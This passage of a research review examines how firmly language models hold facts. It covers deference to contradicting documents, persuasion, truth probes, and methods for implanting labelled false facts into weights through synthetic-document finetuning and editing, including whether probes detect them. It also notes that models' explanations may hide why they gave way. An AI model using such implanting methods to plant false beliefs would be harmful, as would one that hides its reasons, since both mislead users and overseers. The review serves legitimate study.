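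In the experiment with the five newer models, every model kept its answers about familiar facts more often than its answers about less familiar ones. The effect was about equally strong in four of the models, although they differed in how readily they followed the new source. The estimate for the fifth was too imprecise to distinguish from the others. This suggests that resistance depends on something about the fact as well as on deference, since deference alone should make a model give up all its answers at about the same rate under the same pressure. However, part of the effect may come from facts that the models never knew.

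*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* turns the same distinction into a standard for judging models. A model can meet it whether it is stubborn or deferential overall, as long as, on average, it does not defer more often when it is confident than when it is unsure. This standard is more useful for research on firmness than the overall rate of deference, because it compares a model's answers with one another under the same pressure.

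### Deference or a weaker belief?

Sycophancy doesn't explain everything that looks like deference. The Pythia models tested by Du and colleagues had received no training as assistants, so rewards for agreeing with people can't be why they follow a passage. They had learned to predict text, and a text that names a capital in one sentence usually names the same one in the next. Post-training may strengthen or weaken this existing tendency.

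Kumaran and colleagues also report that the models they tested departed from Bayes' theorem by giving too much weight to advice that contradicted their answers, compared with advice that supported them. A general tendency to agree doesn't readily explain this, because it should make a model about as responsive to support as to opposition. The pattern looks more like a specific tendency to treat disagreement as a sign of error.

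A model's explanation may not show whether it has changed its mind or is only complying. In a follow-up experiment in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked eight models to reason step by step about facts that a document contradicted. In 71 cases, all about obscure subjects, the same model followed the document when the document arrived during a conversation but rejected it when told to rely on its own knowledge. The two explanations in these cases had an average similarity score of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for explanations that led to the same answer and 0.14 for explanations of unrelated questions.

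Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, described Tsutomu Seki as a Japanese astronomer, comet discoverer and guitarist whether it accepted or rejected a document that called him a politician. When it rejected the document, it said the claim didn't match what it knew, and when it accepted the document, it suggested that there might be another man with the same name. The model could still state the original facts in both cases, so its parametric knowledge had not disappeared, but its explanations don't show why it gave those facts more weight in one case than in the other. The similarity scores also come from a small program that compares the overall meaning of texts and could miss a short but decisive difference in the argument.

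The models' stated confidence was slightly more informative. On obscure subjects, they reported higher confidence when they already knew the answer, but the correlation was only 0.13, and confidence weakly predicted whether they would follow the document. For Claude, the relationship between confidence and following the document even changed direction depending on the instructions. A model's own confidence rating is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its belief probability.

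How long a change lasts helps show whether a model revised its view or was only being polite, since a polite concession should fade when the conversation moves on. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) measured how often models' changed views on controversial claims lasted through eight unrelated exchanges. With a GPT model and a Mistral model, every persuasion technique increased the share of changes that lasted, and appeals to authority and evidence worked best. A Llama model had its highest rate of lasting change when the researchers used no persuasion technique, so for that model a lasting change is evidence of an unsettled opinion more than of successful persuasion. The claims were also disputed, and a model has less reason to be firm about those than about established facts.

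Prolonging an argument doesn't necessarily change many more of a model's answers. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) reports that when nine models faced three rounds of misleading persuasion, the first round had the largest effect. By the end, GPT-4o, the best of the nine, kept its correct answer to difficult knowledge questions in only 27% of cases. If models abandon many facts at the first challenge and keep most of the rest, a single challenge may identify the weakly held ones almost as well as a long argument. Long arguments would then be useful mainly for testing claims that models keep under ordinary disagreement, as the newer models did with basic claims.

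A more direct test of whether resistance reflects belief is to compare it with the model's hidden states. If giving way were only politeness, a truth probe's score for a statement should not predict whether the model defends it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports an experiment with models finetuned to take on 15 characters from different periods. For each character, the researchers chose 120 statements that people of the period believed, recorded the probe's scores and then challenged the model. The rate at which the models defended statements rose steadily with the score. This is evidence that resistance partly follows an internal signal of truth, although some statements may be more plausible than others, which would raise both their scores and how often the models defend them.

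The pattern did not appear in another finetuned model, where the correlation was close to zero within each category of statement. The researchers suggest that the scores varied too little within categories to show a relationship. In both models, finetuning had shaped the beliefs being tested, so the results may not hold for facts learned in pretraining.

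## Writing false facts into the weights

An argument changes a model's answers only within one conversation. Researchers can also try to replace a fact in the weights, so that the model gives a false version in every new conversation. If models hold established facts more firmly than others, a falsehood that contradicts an established fact should take more training to implant than one that contradicts an obscure fact. It should also be easier to remove afterwards, because much of what the model learned earlier still contradicts it.

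Implanting a falsehood requires more than removing a fact. Unlearning succeeds if the model stops giving an answer, though even that is hard to achieve for facts that appear often in the training text. After implanting, the model has to give a new answer, and if it merely recited that answer, it would hardly count as believing it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, define "belief depth" as how much an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining. They test whether the model uses the fact in related tasks and keeps to it under scrutiny, and whether its hidden states represent the fact as they represent true statements.

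### Three ways to change what a model states

Slocum and colleagues tested three kinds of knowledge editing on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model, usually implanting one fact at a time. One of their false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F.

The simplest method is prompting, which does not change the weights. The researchers had another language model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions to place before the conversation, and used the set that produced the most agreement with the false fact.

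The second method, targeted weight editing, treats part of the network as a lookup table. The researchers used AlphaEdit, which finds the network's vector for a subject, such as the best temperature for baking a cake, and changes the weights so that this vector leads to "450 °F". Such methods work on short claims with one subject and one answer, but the false facts came with several paragraphs of background, so the researchers had to break each fact and its background into many single-sentence edits.

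The third method is synthetic document finetuning:

1. The researchers write a detailed description of a world in which the false fact is true, including background and consequences.
2. A language model uses the description to plan, write and revise 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They average about 500 tokens each.
3. The researchers mix these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the model to predict the text, as in pretraining.

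The web pages help keep the model from bringing up the false fact in unrelated conversations. The training adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Deleting the added weights would restore the original model exactly, so the training overrides the old fact rather than erasing it.

### Four classes of false fact

The 24 false facts fell into four classes of plausibility.

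| Class | Example | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training text |
| Before the training cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV league in 2022 | Reports of a recent event, but not basic knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
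| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science or history |

Doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the gravitational force between them to a quarter under the true inverse-square law, but would cut it to an eighth under an inverse-cube law. Planets could not keep stable orbits under the inverse-cube law, so the false law contradicts many facts besides the textbook formula.

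Slocum and colleagues chose these classes to roughly predict how hard the facts would be to implant, so the finding that egregious facts are harder is partly a check on their judgment. The amount of training each class needed is more informative. The researchers used 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 synthetic documents, and models typically began to give the false answer between 2,000 and 10,000. With 10,000 documents, agreement was already high for subtle falsehoods and for events before the cutoff, but for egregious facts it kept rising up to 40,000.

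Egregious facts also needed more varied training documents. In one comparison, the researchers kept the amount of training fixed but used only 2,000 different documents, so the model saw each one about 20 times. Agreement with one egregious fact fell from 80% to 50%, while agreement with the more plausible facts barely fell.

Both results support the prediction that established facts are harder to overwrite, though the difference is smaller than one might expect. The inverse-square law must appear in a huge amount of text, yet 40,000 documents were enough to make the model use another law in physics problems. This fits the toy model of repetition, in which training towards the opposite answer undoes even a well-learned fact fairly quickly.

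### Using an implanted fact

To test generality, Slocum and colleagues gave the models tasks that never mentioned the false fact. For the baking example, they asked for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the truth or the false fact. The researchers left out responses that did not clearly fit either.

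Prompting and synthetic documents both did well on these tests, but less well with egregious facts in practical tasks. Some effects extended well beyond the false fact itself. A model with the false gravity law gave different estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars, and models trained on English documents also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. AlphaEdit often changed one consequence of a fact and left the others unchanged, and adding more edits per claim did not reliably help. This failure is stronger evidence of the limits of single-sentence edits than of the firmness of the original facts.

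High scores for events after the training cutoff should be interpreted differently. The researchers picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and implanted the claim that they had not happened. The unedited model already treated many of these false claims as likely. It also declined to answer about half of the direct questions about such events, while the finetuned model declined a fifth. Each model's score covers only the questions it answered.

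Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. More variety had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions but a large effect on whether it used the fact elsewhere. A model can therefore state a new fact reliably while the fact remains isolated from the rest of its knowledge, and tests that use only direct questions would not detect this.

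### Keeping to it under scrutiny

The methods differed more clearly when the researchers challenged the models. In one test, they told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Agreement with the false facts fell only slightly in models trained on synthetic documents, but substantially in prompted models.

In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. One implanted false fact was that they approved it by 52% to 48%. After the warning, the prompted model correctly reported that the amendment had failed, while the model trained on documents repeated the false result.

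As a control, Slocum and colleagues told an unedited model to pretend that a false fact was true. It gave the false answer to ordinary questions, but much less often when they also asked it to examine its own reasoning. Finetuned models mostly kept giving the false answer even then, which is evidence that they were not just pretending.

They also mostly kept their answers through four rounds of debate with another language model, though these debates were not always demanding. In the Kansas debate that the researchers print, the opponent mainly argues that a four-point margin was too narrow to have such immediate legal effects. This objection to the story is not evidence that the amendment failed, and a model could answer it without defending anything implausible.

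Stronger evidence had a stronger effect. In another test, the finetuned model appeared to search the web and find a full account of the true facts, and its agreement with the implanted fact dropped substantially. In the reverse test, the researchers gave the unedited model a search result that supported the falsehood. For most kinds of fact, it gave up the true fact about as readily as the finetuned model had given up the false one. By this measure, many implanted facts were roughly as stable as genuine ones, and neither kind was very stable against an apparently authoritative document.

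Egregious facts were the exception in several tests. The model with the false gravity law used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong, it correctly picked out the law. The question implied that the text contained an error, and an inverse-cube law is an obvious candidate. But the same question didn't help with Kansas, where the model quibbled about whether an abortion ban had taken effect and again reported that the amendment had passed. The gravity model seems to have kept enough of its earlier knowledge of physics to recognise the false law when prompted to look for an error.

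This result supports the second prediction, that falsehoods contradicting established facts are easier to dislodge. It also shows why a single belief rate can mislead, since the model would seem to believe the false law if tested only on physics problems and to reject it if tested only on the critique.

### Longer reasoning

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model is more likely to detect an implanted error when it reasons for longer. They used Qwen3 32B, an open model trained to reason before answering, and six false facts, two from each class except events after the cutoff. They asked the model for more reasoning steps, deeper analysis, or simulated thinking lasting anywhere from five seconds to a working day, and in some runs they fixed the number of reasoning tokens. In every case they told it to look for contradictions with other facts it had learned.

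Longer reasoning barely weakened the implanted beliefs. The model switched between the true and false claims during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth if the implanted claim was egregiously false, and towards the implanted claim if it was more plausible. In one example, it recalled the common advice to bake cakes at 350 °F but still settled on 450 °F.

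The researchers stopped at about 1,200 reasoning tokens because beyond that the model only repeated itself. More reasoning could hardly have helped with some facts, such as how Kansas voted, because nobody can work them out from first principles. A model that can no longer readily recall the true result has nothing to reason from. The gravity law is a better test, since a model could derive consequences from it and compare them with what it knows about orbits. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning may not reward models for questioning their own premises. A model trained to do so might find more of the errors.

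### Two probe tests

In the first probe test, the researchers trained an ordinary linear probe on true and false statements about general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted facts. A fact passed only if the probe classified the implanted version as true and the original version as false. Most facts passed, except the egregiously false ones. They passed whether they were implanted by prompting or by finetuning, even though prompted models stopped asserting many of the same facts when challenged. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence of a deep belief.

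The researchers designed the adversarial test to give the probe the best chance of detecting implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained the probe on true and false statements about 59 of these 60 subjects, with the implanted falsehoods correctly labelled as false, and tested it on statements about the remaining one. The probe could succeed only by finding a direction in the hidden states that marked implanted falsehoods in general.

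For most facts and methods, the probe could tell false statements from true ones. With synthetic documents, however, it failed on every false event after the cutoff and on three of the five before it. It detected the subtle and egregious falsehoods.

The result for events after the cutoff is what one would expect if the model had simply learned something new, because nothing in its training contradicted these claims and it had no earlier belief to overcome. Events before the cutoff are more interesting because the training text contained the true version, but only five facts were tested, and three out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. A more flexible probe, or one with more examples, might detect facts that this one missed.

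A probe can detect an implanted fact even if the model believes it, just as a person can believe a claim while remembering that it sounded odd when she first read it. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text, and the probe may have learned to recognise that tone. Slocum and colleagues found that the probe relied partly on features connected with how normal or how hypothetical a text seems. Including true facts implanted in the same way should have stopped the probe from merely recognising synthetic text, but it would not remove a difference in tone between the true and false documents.

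A more decisive test would check whether the model uses the direction that the adversarial probe found. Researchers could shift the model's hidden states along that direction towards "true" and ask it to critique the false gravity law. If the model defended the law instead, the direction would seem to represent doubt about the law. If the model's answer didn't change, the probe would probably have found only a trace of the training documents.

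### Plausibility or contrary training text?

Slocum and colleagues also measured plausibility directly, in two ways. They asked the original model to rate each false fact from 1 to 10, but the ratings were a fairly weak predictor of how well implanting would work. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions with a true and a false answer and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. That probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most of their measures.

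That is a strong relationship for 24 facts, but it predicts the level of belief after training, which isn't the same as resistance to change. Suppose training raises the probability of one false answer from 0.60 to 0.95 and of another from 0.05 to 0.60. Training multiplied the odds of the first by about 13 and those of the second by about 29. By that measure the second belief changed more, even though its lower final level would make it look harder to implant. Researchers could separate resistance from final level by measuring how many documents it takes to produce the same change in the odds for each fact.

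Even then, an implausible claim could be hard to implant because the training text states the true version very often, because the false version conflicts with many other things the model has learned, or because the evidence against it is strong. All three reasons apply to the inverse-cube law, and none applies to an event after the cutoff. The four classes therefore can't show by themselves whether the model holds established facts more firmly because they are well established or only because it has read them many times.

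In the adversarial test, the probe detected all the subtle falsehoods but missed three of the five false events. This suggests that conflict with general knowledge matters as well as direct contradiction in the training text. Newspapers covered the Kansas vote widely, so the training text directly contradicts a false report of it. Hardly anyone would think to write that Roman concrete does not absorb methane, so the training text probably contains few direct contradictions of that falsehood. If only direct contradiction mattered, the subtle falsehoods should have been harder to detect than the false events. However, the sample is tiny and the topics differ in other ways.

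A better experiment would use a model whose training text is public. Researchers could find pairs of true facts that the text states equally often, where many other facts depend on one but almost none depend on the other. They could then implant a false version of each and compare how many documents each requires.

### False facts supplied in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to combine prompting with synthetic documents. They trained one model on documents about many false facts, and before each document they put the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt. They then put a new false fact there and used the model as an ordinary assistant. In effect, the training teaches the model how to treat the marked part of the prompt, not any particular fact.

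A response counted as showing belief only if it acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate for new facts rose from 0.09 in the original Qwen3 8B to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. In a newer model with 27 billion parameters, however, the rate stayed at or below 0.2. That model acted on the fact about 90% of the time, but it mostly cited the prompt when it did.

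These beliefs also gave way more easily than those from ordinary synthetic document finetuning. In one test of 80 facts, the 8-billion-parameter model still asserted the false fact after two rebuttals in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Further training that rewarded the model for not citing the prompt raised the 47% to 55%, but Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this may only have taught it not to mention its source.

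The order of the classes also changed. Egregious facts again scored low, but so did events after the cutoff, which should be the easiest to instil because the model has learned nothing that contradicts them. Sutradhar and Roger think the model identified the prompt as its only possible source for these events and stated this. The low scores for this class therefore seem to reflect Sutradhar and Roger's definition of belief more than any resistance to the claims.

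The researchers looked for hidden doubt with a Jacobian lens, a method that translates a hidden state from the middle of the network into the words it makes more likely. They applied it just after the model had read the fact and counted how many of the top ten words expressed falsity, such as "wrong" or "mistaken".

| Model and fact | Average number of falsity words |
|---|---|
| Original model, false fact | 0.534 |
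| Original model, true fact | 0.007 |
| Model finetuned on one false fact, that fact | 0.006 |
| Model finetuned on one false fact, other false facts | 0.324 |
| Prompt-trained model, false fact | 0.013 |
| Prompt-trained model, true fact | 0.010 |

Training on documents about a single false fact removed nearly all signs of doubt about it, which agrees with the ordinary probe test. The result for the prompt-trained model is harder to interpret. For false statements from another collection, the count was at least 0.31 in an unmarked part of the prompt and close to zero in the marked part. The marking may make the model accept a statement, or it may just suppress the words that would express doubt. Facts that produced more falsity words were less likely to survive the rebuttals in the version with the extra training, but the version without it showed no such relationship.

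The same study found that finetuning on synthetic documents made models more likely to judge invented things real, a side effect that bears on all experiments with such documents. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. The original model gave the invented things an average probability of 0.008 of being real. In 25 models, each finetuned on documents about one false fact, the average was 0.343. The finetuned models' confidence about real things hardly changed.

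Some of the apparent depth of an implanted belief may therefore come from the model getting worse at recognising made-up claims in general. The models were much smaller than the one Slocum and colleagues mainly used, and the effect may be weaker there. Testing for it would be worthwhile, because a model that accepts made-up claims more readily would also be less likely to reject an implanted fact, even one it held loosely.

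### Broad concepts and particular facts

If centrality makes a belief firm, general facts should resist editing more than specific ones. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, tested 13 models of 1 to 123 billion parameters on economics, physics, history and biology. They had GPT-4o arrange each subject as a hierarchy, with broad concepts at the root, subtopics in the middle and specific cases at the ends, called leaves. They then used 1 to 10,000 training examples to try to replace facts at each level, with AlphaEdit and with an unlearning method that redirects the model to a new answer.

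Root facts reached the lowest maximum accuracy, intermediate facts reached a moderate one, and leaf facts could reach nearly perfect accuracy with fewer examples. Quine's web of belief predicts this order. But the nearly perfect results can't be typical, because the best accuracy editing otherwise achieved in any subject was 50% to 60%, in economics.

The order also has a simpler possible explanation. A change to a broad concept has to carry over to everything below it, so a root fact could score lower than a leaf fact because more answers have to change with it, even if the fact itself is no harder to change. Broad concepts probably also appear more often in the training text. Comparing only the answers to the direct question about each fact, with frequency held constant, would show whether centrality itself makes a fact resistant to change.

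Luo and colleagues are also inconsistent about where edits spread too far. In their summary of the findings, they report that this happens especially at higher levels of the hierarchy, but in their results section they report that it happens especially at lower levels. Until they resolve this, the study gives little guidance on how changes spread between levels.

The differences between subjects are clearer. Facts about history were the hardest to update, and in some cases accuracy on them hardly changed even with many examples. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, history was also among the subjects on which models gave way least to users' mistaken opinions. Similar results from two such different kinds of pressure are mild evidence that the firmness is a property of the facts themselves, although four subjects are too few to establish a ranking.

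### What a rational revision would change

These experiments don't establish how much else a model should change when it accepts a new fact. If gravity followed an inverse-cube law, the year might have a different length, or something else might keep it the same, and the false fact alone doesn't determine which. Slocum and colleagues write the answers to such questions into the description from which they generate the documents, so their models don't have to work out every consequence.

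Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing* that knowledge editing is a form of belief revision and has the same unsolved problems. One is that most connections between facts are probabilistic rather than logical, so nobody can simply list the answers that an edit should change. They therefore built a partly artificial set of facts for which they could calculate how an ideal reasoner would update by Bayes' theorem. An edited model fell short of this standard when they tested it.

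Suppose that in some body of text, 60% of people who studied law went into politics, compared with 10% of everyone else. An edit then changes a chemist's field of study to law. If nothing else in the text bears on her career, a model that meets the standard should raise the probability that she went into politics from 0.10 to 0.60. A model that names law as her subject but leaves the probability at 0.10 has learned to complete a sentence without revising its beliefs. Luo and colleagues report that models often gave the new answer to a direct question but still gave the old one when the question was reversed, even though both questions concerned the same fact.

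A rational reasoner would also consider where the new information came from. Forty thousand documents that one system generated from one description should count for far less than 40,000 independent reports, and a reasoner should mostly discount them if they carry a warning that they are false. Slocum and colleagues put such warnings at the top of every synthetic document, and in one version the warnings identified exactly which claims were false. The model could recognise the warnings when asked about the documents, but training on them implanted the more plausible facts almost as well as training without warnings. Changing how credible the people and institutions in the documents were also made little difference. The warnings clearly weakened the implanted belief only for egregious facts.
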